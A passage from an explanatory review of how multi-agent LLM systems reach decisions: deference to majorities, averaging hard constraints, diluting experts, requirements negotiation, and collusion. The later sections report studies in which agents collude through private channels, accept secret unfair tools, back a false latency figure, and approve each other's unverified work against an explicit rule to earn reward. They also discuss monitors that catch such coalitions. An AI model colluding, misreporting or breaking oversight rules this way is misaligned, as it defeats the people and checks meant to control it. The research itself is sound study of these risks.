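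Most cases of agents giving way to the majority appear to be classified under another label, "social convergence without verification", which covers agents that agree because others agree or that treat the consensus itself as evidence. Pitre and colleagues applied this label to 1,053 debates, about a third of the total. It belongs to a wider category, premature consensus, which appeared in 59.6% of debates. Some low-signal contributions may also be deference, since an agent that has given way often has little to add.

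Transcripts cannot show how common deference is. Some agents in the 1,053 debates might have changed their answers even without peers, as more than a third of the agents in Hao and colleagues' study did. An agent can also give way and then write a reasonable argument for its new position, which would make it look persuaded. Transcripts are also hard to label. When Pitre and colleagues asked models to classify whole transcripts directly, the models did poorly on the finer distinctions.

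In debates with three agents, the group overrode an initially correct minority in 11.4% of cases, while such a minority prevailed in 7.9%. With seven agents, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%.

### Different constraints instead of competing answers

None of these experiments gave each agent its own hard constraint. The agents were all answering the same question, so an answer that several of them shared was more likely to be right. Hao and colleagues found that agents with a wrong answer and at least one correct peer switched to a correct answer more often than agents with a correct answer switched to a wrong one. The difference was nearly 9 percentage points after adjusting for how many peers supported each agent's first answer.

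Security can learn about the downsides of its preferences from Cost and Networking, but it has no reason to treat their two votes for public access as evidence about its own constraint.

Specialists are also more likely to be alone in knowing the right answer. Several agents know the answer to a typical test question, but the Security agent may be the only one that knows why access must be private. A lone agent seldom persuades the others. When Hao and colleagues controlled how many of an agent's four peers were right, the agent answered correctly 14.0% of the time with one correct peer, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

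A specialist may, however, have stronger reasons to hold out. Agents in Mansuri and colleagues' experiments withheld dissent least on HiddenBench, where each private clue rules out an option, and most on the medical cases, where most clues were neutral. The rule that access must be private eliminates six of the payment service's twelve configurations, so Security should be able to defend it more easily than a debater can defend a hunch about an exam question. A rule that needs interpretation, such as one about other services on shared equipment, would be harder to defend. The percentages from debates are therefore poor estimates for specialists, though specialists probably yield in the same ways.

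Deference matters most when every agent has a veto. The other agents can't outvote Security, so a constraint it has raised is mainly at risk if Security miscalculates and accepts a deal below its own threshold, or if it gives way to the majority.

### Protecting a lone objection

Most of these debates began with independent answers and the agents conformed anyway, so collecting private first votes may not be enough. The votes may help more if each agent can still see its own. With its first answer in view, Qwen3.5-4B gave in 8% of the time instead of 89%. Llama-3.1-8B gave in more often, so an organisation would have to test the model it uses. Software can also use stored first votes to detect when an agent has dropped a hard constraint and prompt it to name the new fact that justified the change.

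Discouraging every change of mind does more harm than good. Li and colleagues calculated what would have happened in 6,525 debates if the first majority had always stood. This would have kept 251 correct majorities from turning wrong but prevented 804 corrections. Hao and colleagues tried a prompt that encouraged independence on the fifth of cases in which an agent seemed most likely to switch. Harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy did not detectably change. When they used the answer key to select stable agents that were right but likely to yield, the prompt raised accuracy by 14.6 points.

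A working group has no known correct answer to check its decision against, but specialists can partly make up for this because everyone knows which agent represents which constraint. An organisation can make hard constraints difficult to withdraw and leave preferences open to persuasion. It can also avoid telling agents to value harmony, which takes no extra effort.

Using different models for different agents has weaker support. In Yao and colleagues' debates without a judge, two Qwen agents and one Llama agent scored 73.0% on MMLU-Pro, while three Qwen agents scored 72.1%. On CommonsenseQA, a pair of different models scored 81.0%, while the pairs using the same model scored 83.6% and 83.7%. Different models may overlook different things, but a new model in the cost role would still argue for the cheapest option, so Security would gain no support. Assigning roles is not enough either. Pitre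 and colleagues' teams included roles such as skeptic and verifier, but these had no detectable effect on failures.

A protected minority report addresses the isolation more directly. It is a written objection that stays attached to a proposal until somebody with authority resolves it, so the agent that files it does not have to persuade the others. Pitre and colleagues recommend preserving and checking minority answers, but they did not test a procedure for this. In the payment service, Security would write in its report that public access breaks its rule and that only the head of security can grant an exception. The coordinator could not adopt public access without that exception, however many agents preferred it.

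Security should be able to withdraw such a report only by naming a new fact or a waiver. Otherwise it could give way to the majority here as easily as in the discussion. The report should also have to cite a written rule. If it didn't, Security could use a report to demand dedicated inspection, which it prefers but no rule requires, and block the only feasible configuration.

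## Compromise on requirements that cannot be averaged

A group can get past an agent's objection without overruling it by offering the agent half of what it asked for. Suppose the payment service's security agent insists on private access and some form of inspection, while the cost agent would rather pay for neither. The cost agent offers to accept private access if the security agent gives up inspection. The resulting configuration has two regions, private access and no inspection, at $8,000 a month and 25 milliseconds. Each agent has conceded one point, but the configuration breaks the security agent's hard constraint, which requires both private access and inspection.

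The same two agents can safely compromise on the type of inspection. Security prefers dedicated equipment and Cost prefers none, but neither preference is a requirement. Shared inspection, the middle value, still satisfies the constraint that there be some inspection, and it is part of the only feasible configuration.

Splitting the difference on a number carries the same risk. If Networking proposes a latency of 35 milliseconds and Cost offers 55, the midpoint is 45, which exceeds Networking's limit of 40. A midpoint is guaranteed to meet an upper or lower limit only if both starting positions meet it.

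### What averaging is good for

Averaging works well on independent estimates of the same quantity. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, recall Francis Galton's finding that the median of many fairgoers' guesses came within 0.8% of an ox's weight. If *N* guesses have independent errors with variance σ² and share a bias *b*, the expected squared error of their average is

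b² + σ²/N

Averaging more guesses reduces the error that varies from guess to guess, but not the bias they share. When Fortuna and Bertalanič had teams of up to 30 copies of a model make rough numerical estimates, the shared bias accounted for about 87% of the squared error, and averaging reduced the error by only about 6%.

The Security and Cost agents are stating hard constraints, not estimates of the same unknown number, so there are no opposite errors for averaging to cancel.

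Averaging can also suit preferences. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Llama-3.3-70B agents chose where to forage on a nine-step scale. Each step up offered more points but raised the risk of capture by a predator. Alone, agents instructed to be cautious chose 3.1 on average, and agents instructed to take risks chose 7.2. When the researchers paired the two types and used the midpoint of their choices, the pairs foraged at 5.9. Each member earned 15.9 points per trial, about twice what cautious agents earned alone, but the capture rate was 41.7%, up from 14.5% for cautious agents alone. That may be a good trade for an agent that merely prefers safety, but it would have broken a hard limit of 20% on the risk of capture.

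Both partners moved toward each other, but the cautious ones moved further, whereas in human pairs the bolder partner did. This is some reason for concern because a security agent is often the cautious party, although the experiment used one older model and no hard constraints.

Discussion can also reduce the differences between specialists. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes a study in which agents in three roles scored the importance of criteria for healthcare operations. Before discussion, the roles differed clearly in the expected direction on all 12 measures. After the agents exchanged arguments, the difference remained clear on only one measure and had reversed on three, although the role descriptions had not changed.

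### Teams that dilute their expert

*Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team uses what its best member knows. Four agents answered individually, discussed the problem for four rounds and answered again. A majority vote on the final answers decided the team's answer.

In one set of three tasks, the researchers made one agent the expert by giving the expert information only to that agent. In two of the tasks, teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon or a fire at sea. In the third, a version of the student-president task, they ranked four candidates. Each team consisted of four copies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, four of GPT-4o-mini, or two of each. The table gives the average error, which is the total number of places by which the items in a ranking are out of position.

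| Task | Expert alone | Team of four experts | Team with one expert, not named | Team with one expert, named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon survival | 15.0 | 16.2 | 25.1 | 25.4 |
| Lost at sea | 21.4 | 19.1 | 31.8 | 30.6 |
| Student president | 2.6 | 1.8 | 6.1 | 4.6 |

Four experts together did about as well as one alone, so discussion did little harm. A team with a single expert can fall short because it doesn't identify the expert, or because it knows who the expert is and still doesn't use the expert's answer. Telling the team who the expert is removes the first cause, but it made almost no difference on the two survival tasks, so nearly all of the loss there came from failing to use the expert. On the student-president task, it removed a little under half of the loss.

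The instructions that named the expert also told the other agents to adopt its whole ranking, change it only for a clear reason, and avoid averaging. Yet in one conversation, after the expert explained why a heating unit belonged low on the list, another agent proposed moving it up to eighth place as a compromise. An automatic search for better instructions eventually produced instructions to copy the expert exactly. With these, the error on the Moon task fell from 23.2 to 16.8, still above the expert's 13.6 when working alone.

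Pappu and colleagues had Gemini 3.0 Pro label such moves in the conversations. Teams whose non-experts proposed more compromises fell further short of the expert, with correlations of 0.55 on the Moon task and 0.69 on the student-president task. Teams whose non-experts adopted the expert's view more often did better. There was no significant relationship on the lost-at-sea task. These correlations do not establish that the compromises caused the losses.

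Across teams of two, four and eight agents, larger teams fell further behind the expert on all three tasks, whether or not the researchers named the expert. The correlations between team size and this gap ranged from 0.32 to 0.59.

### How far teams fell short on benchmarks

Pappu and colleagues also gave teams of four different models 100 problems from each of five benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult academic questions) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). The expert on these teams could change from problem to problem, because a weaker model sometimes answers correctly where a stronger one fails.

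| Benchmark | Team, best model first | Best model alone | Team, expert not named | Team, expert named | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | GPT-5, o3-mini, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | o4-mini, Claude Opus 4, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4 | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
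| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3 Haiku, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

The paper's main result is that teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. This compares teams that don't know which member is the expert with the last column, the score a team would get by picking a correct member whenever there was one. On Humanity's Last Exam, for example, the team scored 28.0%, which is 41.1% below the 47.5% in the last column. Compared with the best single model, the same teams lost two percentage points or less on four benchmarks and 10.5 on MATH-500.

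When teams were told which member was the expert, they beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks, and their shortfall against the last column shrank to between 3.7% and 24.2%. Pappu and colleagues conclude that failing to use the expert is the main problem. But on GPQA Diamond, SimpleQA and MATH-500, naming the expert closed more than half of the gap, so failing to identify the expert accounted for more of the shortfall there. Literal averaging cannot explain errors on multiple-choice questions, which are more likely to occur when a majority outvotes the only correct member.

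An organisation with specialist agents can usually identify the expert from its role. Security, for example, is responsible for access rules. The survival tasks are therefore the more worrying comparison, because their teams knew whom to follow and still moved items toward the middle.

### The same habit can blunt a saboteur

Pappu and colleagues also gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to make the team's result worse. The teams' performance barely declined on the Moon and lost-at-sea tasks. The researchers suggest that averaging reduces a saboteur's influence as it does an expert's. They ran each condition only three times, gave none of the other agents expert information, and did not test the explanation directly.

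Averaging probably protects a ranking better than it protects a deal that agents can block. In the construction negotiations described earlier, a single adversarial agent noticeably reduced GPT-4's success. The protection can also work against specialists, because a group that discounts whichever member is furthest from the rest will discount a security agent that is alone in insisting on private access, just as it would a saboteur. The group can tell the two apart by checking the rule the agent cites.

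### A 500-millisecond check and a 30-millisecond limit

Agents can sometimes avoid compromise by adding an option that none of them had proposed. *QUARE* (Cheng, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which five agents negotiate the requirements for a piece of software. The agents represent safety, efficiency, sustainability, trustworthiness and responsibility, and all five are GPT-4o-mini with different instructions. Each writes requirements from the same project description. Software finds pairs of requirements with similar wording, and a language model classifies each pair as redundant or conflicting. The agents then have up to three rounds to propose, criticise and revise.

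In the paper's main example, the agents design a self-driving car's sensor fusion, the step that combines readings from several sensors. Safety requires it to take at most 500 milliseconds, so that two channels can verify the result. Efficiency requires at most 30 milliseconds, because the car replans its movements every 100 milliseconds.

The two limits are compatible as written, since a system that finishes in 30 milliseconds also finishes within 500. The conflict arises because Safety actually requires the checks to run, and they may need up to 500 milliseconds. Safety's wording leaves that time implicit.

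The midpoint of the two numbers, 265 milliseconds, would work for neither agent. It is nearly nine times Efficiency's limit and spans more than two and a half planning cycles. It is within Safety's stated limit of 500 milliseconds, but it would cut off any safety check that needs more than 265.

The agents reached a different solution:

1. Efficiency rejected the 500-millisecond proposal because it would take five times as long as a planning cycle.
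2. Safety proposed a fast path of at most 30 milliseconds for 95% of cases and a thorough path of at most 500 milliseconds when something looked abnormal. Efficiency replied that the thorough path must not hold up planning, that the fast path must cover at least 99% of cases, and that the car needs a fallback.
3. Safety accepted these conditions. The car keeps planning with the fast path's results while the thorough check runs separately.

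The first proposals treated sensor fusion as one process with one duration. Splitting it into two gave each agent a separate duration. Cheng and colleagues say the result satisfies both agents' core constraints, but each agent also gave something up. The efficiency agent's absolute limit now applies to only 99% of cases. The safety agent's thorough check now runs only after an anomaly, and the car may go through about five planning cycles before the check finishes. The new design breaks the safety rule if that rule requires verification before the car acts, which someone who knows the rule's purpose has to decide.

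The same approach could work for the payment service, where Security's rule about shared inspection equipment left none of the twelve configurations feasible. The organisation could move the old marketing website to other equipment, an option outside the original table. The configuration with shared inspection costs $8,500, so the move could add up to $500 a month to the service's bill without exceeding the budget. To find this option, the agents have to ask what the rule protects instead of bargaining over how much of it to keep.

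### Weighted sums and the unresolved conflicts

QUARE's negotiations resolved only 25.0% of the conflicts they detected, while a competing system, MARE, resolved 66.7%. Cheng and colleagues explain that QUARE detected 3.2 times as many conflicts. For every 100 conflicts MARE found, QUARE found about 320 and resolved about 80, slightly more than MARE's 67. But QUARE also left about 240 unresolved, compared with MARE's 33.

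The system keeps a record of these conflicts and passes them to a step called priority-weighted integration. Cheng and colleagues describe the aim of the negotiation as finding the requirement *r* that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(r)

where *Q*ᵢ(*r*) is how well *r* serves agent *i*'s concern and *w*ᵢ is the weight of that concern. The weights are equal unless a project changes them. The system only approximates this sum, but adding up scores across agents has the same weakness as adding up points for a single agent. Suppose the payment service's three agents score two configurations from 0 to 100:

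| Configuration | Security | Cost | Networking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions, private access, shared inspection | 90 | 30 | 60 | 60.0 |
| Two regions, public access, no inspection | 0 | 90 | 100 | 63.3 |

The second configuration wins even though Security gave it the lowest possible score. Giving Security more than about 36% of the total weight would reverse this result, but the threshold could differ for other scores.

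A safer method is to let the agents' vetoes remove the infeasible configurations first, then maximise the weighted sum over the rest. If none remain, the software returns no winner, and the organisation knows it needs a new option or a waiver. An unrestricted weighted sum returns a winner even when every configuration is infeasible, which hides the problem.

### What 94.9% similarity measures

Cheng and colleagues report a text similarity of 94.9% between the initial requirements and the integrated ones as evidence that QUARE preserves what the agents originally meant. They measured it with BERTScore, which uses a language model to represent each word in its context as a list of numbers. BERTScore then matches each word with the most similar word in the other text and averages the similarities.

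A high similarity score can hide the weakening of a requirement in a handoff, because "the service must be private" and "the service should be private" differ in only one word. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) discusses studies in which BERTScore and similar measures stayed high even when one sentence negated the other.

Similarity scores can also miss changed numbers. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that sentences reporting a 2% and a 20% increase in revenue had a similarity of 0.97. In another example, increases of 4% and 40% scored as more similar than increases of 3.56% and 4%. QUARE uses one of the two language models tested in the paper to compute its similarity scores. That model usually identified the largest of several changes to the same sentence, but did no better than chance at some comparisons between different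 sentences. Raising a latency limit from 30 to 300 milliseconds might therefore barely affect QUARE's score.

A good resolution can even lower the score. Splitting sensor fusion into two paths requires new text, which reduces the similarity, whereas leaving both original requirements in place would keep it at 100%. QUARE's similarity was 100.0% immediately after the negotiation because that stage records its decisions separately and does not rewrite the requirements. The figure therefore does not show whether the agents had settled their conflicts well.

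### Proposals, objections and replies

Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ArgRE*, later replaced the weighted resolution of conflicts with formal argumentation. Their system turns a negotiation into a list of arguments and records which arguments attack which. It accepts an argument if nothing attacks it, or if accepted arguments attack all of its attackers. The sensor example needs three arguments:

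- *a*₁, from Safety: sensor fusion may take 500 milliseconds, to allow verification.
- *a*₂, from Efficiency: 500 milliseconds is too long, and the limit must be 30.
- *a*₃, from Safety: use a fast path of 30 milliseconds and a thorough path of 500.

The objection *a*₂ attacks *a*₁. The revision *a*₃ attacks *a*₁, which it replaces, and *a*₂, which it answers. Nothing attacks *a*₃, so the system accepts it and therefore rejects the two arguments it attacks. An auditor who asks why the 500-millisecond proposal changed can follow the attacks back to Efficiency's objection.

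This kind of record guarantees that the decision follows from the listed arguments and attacks. Anyone can repeat the calculation, and an expert who disputes an attack can delete it and see the new result in less than a second. But a language model extracts the arguments from the conversation. The calculation cannot show whether those arguments are true, whether any are missing, or whether a reply really answers an objection.

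Suppose the Cost agent proposes public access for the payment service, and the Security agent objects that one of its rules forbids public access. Cost then revises the proposal to public access with approval after launch. If the system records this revision as an answer to the objection, the revision defeats both the original proposal and the objection, and the system accepts it. The resulting configuration breaks a hard constraint, even though its justification is completely traceable.

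A missing attack can also bring back an old proposal. The full version of the sensor example has six arguments because Safety revises its proposal twice. Safety's first revision and Efficiency's first objection had kept the original 500-millisecond proposal out. The second revision then defeats the first, and the consensus statement defeats the objection. Nothing else attacks the original, so the system accepts it again alongside the final design. Cheng and colleagues treat the original proposal as a record of the original intent and rely on a later step to merge the two.

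When two requirements conflict, the outcome depends on how cautious the acceptance rule is. In one test, the fast path conflicted with a limit on power use. The cautious rule accepted neither requirement and left the gap for a person to review. The more permissive rule, which used the project's priorities, kept the fast path and postponed the power limit. If that limit is a hard constraint, using priorities lets it be traded for speed, much as a weighted sum would.

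Across five projects, ArgRE could reconstruct a complete history for 40.9% of the accepted requirements, but for only 19.0% in the self-driving project. Three raters scored its justifications at 4.32 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for a version without argumentation. They saw the argument records for ArgRE but only the final requirements for the other version, so ArgRE was almost certain to have some advantage. The raters also agreed only weakly.

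ArgRE's requirements covered 84.7% of the applicable clauses in safety and security standards, compared with 98.2% without argumentation, a difference that was not statistically significant. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the difference to stricter acceptance. When a revision replaces an earlier proposal, anything it fails to repeat is lost. That can include the only statement of a hard constraint, so the agent responsible for that constraint needs to check the final wording against its own rules.

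## Collusion among some of the agents

A security agent that checks the final wording against its own rules can still lose if the other agents work together against it. Collusion is coordination toward an aim that breaks the rules or harms the joint objective. It takes at least two agents, so the lone covert blocker in the voting games was not colluding.

Many definitions are narrower. Ren, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *When Autonomy Goes Rogue*, require secrecy, a departure from the designer's intended rules, and a benefit to the colluders at others' expense. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, point out that it can be hard to say whether a simple AI system intends anything. They also count as collusion cases where the agents' interests are compatible but their operator would not want them to cooperate. The wider definition suits specialist agents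 because two of them could agree in front of the third to ignore a rule, even if neither gained by it.

### Two votes against one

Suppose the payment service adopts any configuration that gets two of the three votes. The Cost and Networking agents vote for two regions with public access and no inspection. This configuration costs $7,000 a month and has a latency of 25 milliseconds, both well within the limits, but it breaks both parts of Security's hard constraint.

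The result alone does not show collusion, because each of the two agents may have checked the configuration against its own constraint and found nothing wrong. In that case, the voting rule is at fault, and the remedy is to give Security a veto rather than to make the agents more honest.

The same two votes are collusion if the agents coordinate to get around a rule. Suppose the organisation has told all three agents that the configuration must meet every hard constraint. Shared inspection adds 10 milliseconds, but Networking reports that it adds 20, which would put two regions at 45 milliseconds, over the limit. Cost knows the true figure but agrees to support the false one. Two regions with private access and dedicated inspection cost too much, so no configuration seems to meet every constraint. Networking and Cost then vote through the one they prefer. A veto alone would not solve this,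 because Security might rely on the false figure and request a waiver.

| How Cost and Networking came to vote alike | What it is | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Each checked only its own constraint. | A bad voting rule | A veto for Security |
| They openly agreed to vote together, as the rules allow. | An ordinary majority coalition under a bad voting rule | A veto for Security |
| They run on the same model and answered alike. | Accidental agreement | A veto, and not counting the votes as two independent opinions |
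| They agreed to support a false latency figure. | Collusion | Checking the figure and examining the agents' messages |

Open trading of concessions is different. The Security agent might give up dedicated inspection if the Cost agent stops arguing against the $1,000 for private access. Both agents give up preferences, the Networking agent can see the deal, and the resulting configuration is feasible. Legislators make similar bargains when they trade votes.

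A trade becomes collusion when the agents exchange something they have no authority to give. Security might overlook missing inspection on one service in return for Cost overlooking an overspend on another. The organisation sets both constraints, and neither agent may waive them. Vetoes do not prevent this, because the agent that should object has agreed not to.

### Agreement without coordination

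Copies of a model often make the same choice without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions that researchers had earlier put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the instruction was just to pick an option, with no mention of matching anyone, the models chose the same option more often than the people did. Models from the same family matched more often than mixed groups did.

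Agents that try to make the same choice can do so very reliably without negotiating. *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) simulated robots that had to reach different goals on a grid. When several robots wanted the same goal, each robot's own copy of a model chose which robot should have it. The prompt stated that the other robots were using identical models and deciding independently. With five of the seven models tested, the copies agreed at the first attempt in more than 90% of conflicts, and with one of those five they agreed in 99.0%. The rates for the other two models were 70.7% and 60.6%. Most conflicts involved two robots, which would agree half the time if they chose at random.

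Matching votes from the Cost and Networking agents are weak evidence of collusion, particularly if both run on the same model. The evidence would be stronger if the two agents voted differently in comparison runs where they could not talk to each other.

### Measuring the loss that a coalition causes

Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *COLOSSEUM*, built a set of tests around such comparisons. Each agent controls some of the choices, and a joint score *F* measures how well all the choices together serve the task. For a coalition *S* of at least two agents, the loss is

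Δ = F(x\*) − F(x̃_S, x̄_−S)

Here x̃_S is what the coalition chooses, and x̄_−S is what the remaining agents would choose anyway. In theory x\* is the best possible outcome, but agents seldom find it, so Nakamura and colleagues interpret x\* as what the same system produces in normal operation, without collusion.

Suppose the payment service's joint score is the number of agents whose hard constraints hold, and the agents normally find the feasible configuration, which scores 3. The configuration with public access and no inspection scores 2, so the loss is 1.

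The score has to include whatever the coalition might sacrifice. If it covered only cost and latency, public access without inspection would beat the feasible configuration on both, and the measure would show a gain. Nakamura and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score for side effects such as leaked private information.

Even a well-chosen score cannot show what caused the loss. The score would also be 1 if Cost and Networking had voted independently, or if Networking had made an honest mistake about latency.

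A second measure, coalition advantage, is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition's members. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice, so a positive value means that the members chose better for themselves than the others did.

### Nineteen models with a private channel

In the main test, Nakamura and colleagues had teams of agents divide up software tasks. Each agent had its own skills, available hours and costs, and the whole team shared one objective. The agents discussed the tasks on a public board and then each claimed one. In half the runs, two agents chosen at random could also talk on a private channel. The prompts did not suggest collusion, and presented the private channel the same way as the public one.

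The researchers ran 19 models on ten versions of the problem, with and without the channel. A language model rated the conversations for collusion from 0 to 5, using three sets of questions.

| Effect of adding the private channel | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collusion rating of the messages | +0.51 | +0.35 to +0.71 |
| Coalition advantage | +0.31 | −0.52 to +1.19 |

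The messages became more collusive, but the pairs did not reliably gain from it. Nakamura and colleagues use the term "collusion on paper" for agents that plan to collude in text but often choose actions that don't carry out the plan. Lack of opportunity does not seem to be the reason, because colluding pairs of Kimi-K2-Instruct agents gained no significant advantage even when they could claim tasks before everyone else and better tasks were open to them.

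Some of the rise in ratings may reflect harmless conversation. A 2 on one of the rating scales means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. In one private message that the paper presents as unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which task it is claiming and suggests that they avoid duplicates. The same message would have been helpful on the public board. Other messages were plainly worse. In one, an agent planned to claim a task that a colleague had already chosen, so that the colleague would switch to another task and the agent and its partner would benefit.

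Three people also rated 36 of the conversations. The model's rankings correlated with theirs at 0.37 to 0.67, depending on the questions. The model's ratings matched the human consensus about as well as a single human rater's did, so they are usable but rough.

Because ten runs are too few to judge any single model, Nakamura and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini 50 times with and without the channel. They picked this model because its coalition advantage had looked high. The channel raised that advantage by 2.18 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30) and the model's collusion rating by only 0.13. The repeated result is less convincing because they chose the model for its high result, and the interval nearly reaches zero. Still, this is some evidence that a private channel can change what agents do more than what they write.

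### Why both messages and actions matter

Across the 19 models, the rise in collusion ratings of their messages did not correlate significantly with the rise in coalition advantage. An auditor who read only the messages in these tests would have flagged many pairs that gained nothing, and might have overlooked GPT-4.1-mini.

An auditor who looks only at actions would miss every plan that failed, and could mistake luck or poor decisions by the rest of the team for a coalition. Failed plans matter because the same agents might succeed on an easier task. In the payment service, the auditor needs the vote to see that Security's constraint failed, and the messages to see whether Cost knew that Networking's latency figure was false.

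Nakamura and colleagues tested remedies for both problems. One remedy was a monitoring model that read the private channel and reported any coalition on the public board. With pairs of GPT-5.4-mini agents instructed to collude, the monitor cut the average coalition advantage from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 paired runs. The monitor was told to flag any private agreement about who takes which task, so the test does not show how well it would tell collusion from ordinary planning.

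The other remedy is to let agents check claims against a fixed record. In a meeting-scheduling task, hostile agents repeatedly announced that a colleague was away. Other agents believed this in 8 of 40 cases, but in none of 40 when they could see such a record of the colleague's real availability. In the payment service, Security could similarly check a record of measured latencies and detect Networking's false figure, whether Networking was colluding or mistaken.

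### When agents compete

The teams in the task-allocation tests shared one objective and had little to gain from working against each other. Specialists may be closer to competitors, especially if the organisation rewards each for its own results.

Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, tested agents in two four-player games, one about bluffing and one about a shared resource. They offered an agent either a private channel to one other player or secret strategic hints for itself and one other player. They told the agent that the tool was secret and unfair to the others, and the agent could decline without penalty. Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. In games with four small models, the resulting alliances coordinated against the other players and gained a lasting lead in points.

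Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all of these offers. When the researchers described the same tools neutrally, the two models accepted them 49% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and tool. Claude had also refused tools that were openly available to all players, so its refusals may have had little to do with unfairness.

Removing the instructions to win changed how some models behaved. GPT-4.1 accepted the secret hints 14% of the time instead of 100%, though it still always accepted the private channel. All eight open-weight models behaved as before. Dropping competitive instructions could therefore help a little, but an organisation would do better not to give two of its specialists a channel that the third cannot read.

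### Two reviewers and a rule that rules out approval

Reciprocal approval is easier to study when two agents review each other's work, and Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) designed a game of this kind in *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*. *Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) reports that Shi and colleagues found mutual approval in 94% of trajectories across ten models. A trajectory is a series of episodes played by the same pair, and it counts if mutual approval occurs in at least one episode.

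Cahyono used the game to study whether the behaviour lasts. Each episode has three stages:

1. Each agent checks a different piece of code for bugs and records its answer.
2. The agents exchange evidence in two rounds of messages, with at most 200 characters per message.
3. Each agent accepts or rejects the other's work.

The rule lets an agent accept the other's work only on the basis of its complete log, a record of every tool call. The logs run from 2,000 to 24,000 characters and never fit, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject. But agents earn 10 points for each verdict that matches whether the work was correct, and accepting usually earns more than rejecting.

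Cahyono let pairs of agents play until both had accepted in two episodes, then saved their history and resumed play from it under different conditions. Each of three models had 15 saved histories. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the reward continued | 83% | 100% | 100% |
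| The agents learned that rewards had stopped | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Unexplained loss of 10 points for each acceptance | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same loss, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards stopped and one agent lost its memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards continued and one agent lost its memory | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Rewards stopped and both agents lost their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

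Pairs that never had a reward never approved each other's work, so the reward appears necessary to start the behaviour. Once it had started, the agents' memory sustained it. Removing one agent's memory made it a newcomer, and without rewards the newcomer never accepted unverified work, but the agent that kept its memory still did so in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts, in the order of the table. With rewards, many pairs returned to mutual approval.

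These rates may be high because Cahyono used only pairs that had started approving each other within ten episodes. The behaviour was also less persistent when GPT-6-Luna pairs answered questions from a database instead of checking code. On that task, the notice that rewards had stopped reduced mutual approval to 1 of 25 episodes.

Cahyono then removed the limit on message length, told the agents they could now send complete logs, and planted faults in one agent's work. The other agent accepted the faulty work in 0, 0 and 2 of 45 cases for the three models. Agents with no memory of earlier episodes never accepted it.

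### Collusion or a workaround

Whether this behaviour was collusion is debatable. The agents broke an explicit rule that they could have obeyed, since they could always reject. In 9 of the 45 histories, mutual approval began with an explicit agreement in the messages, such as a proposal to accept if the conclusions seemed reasonable. These pairs meet the definition of collusion because they coordinated to break a rule.

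The other 36 pairs are harder to classify because they had no explicit agreement, and each agent may have decided separately that a summary was good enough. In the replacement test, an agent that depended on its partner's cooperation should have stopped when the partner was gone. DeepSeek's agents barely changed, which suggests that they had decided separately. GPT-6-Luna and Gemini accepted less often beside a newcomer than beside their old partner, so their behaviour depended partly on the partner.

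Cahyono also used ten saved histories to test whether GPT-6-Luna pairs that approved each other would break other rules. When an auditor asked whether the complete log had arrived, the agents told the truth in all 60 answers, even though answering "no" lost their partner 10 points. When the partner admitted that its answer might be wrong and asked for approval as a favour, the agents accepted incorrect work in only 2 of 27 cases. Under a new rule that required just the last line of the test results, they rejected the work in all five cases where that line was missing. Agents trying to protect each other would probably have done worse on at least one of these tests.

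On this evidence, most of the pairs seem more likely to have had the same bad habit than to have conspired. Cahyono similarly says the behaviour starts as a reasonable adaptation to a rule that cannot be followed, but is more critical of agents that continue after learning that the reward has stopped.

The workaround is still not safe, because a summary can leave out the one test that failed. The agents caught the planted faults when they could read the complete log, but this does not show that they would catch errors hidden by a summary. It also does not show that they had returned to the rule, because an agent willing to accept a good summary would also reject a log with an obvious fault.

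An organisation can create the same conflict by accident. Suppose Security may approve the payment service's network settings only after reading the complete list of access rules, but the form for sending evidence holds 200 characters. If the organisation also measures Security and Networking by how many services they launch, the two agents may soon be approving each other's summaries. The organisation could fix this by letting agents attach the full record. If a record is too long or too confidential to send, the organisation could add a third verdict, "could not verify", which passes the decision to a person. Cahyono did not test this option.

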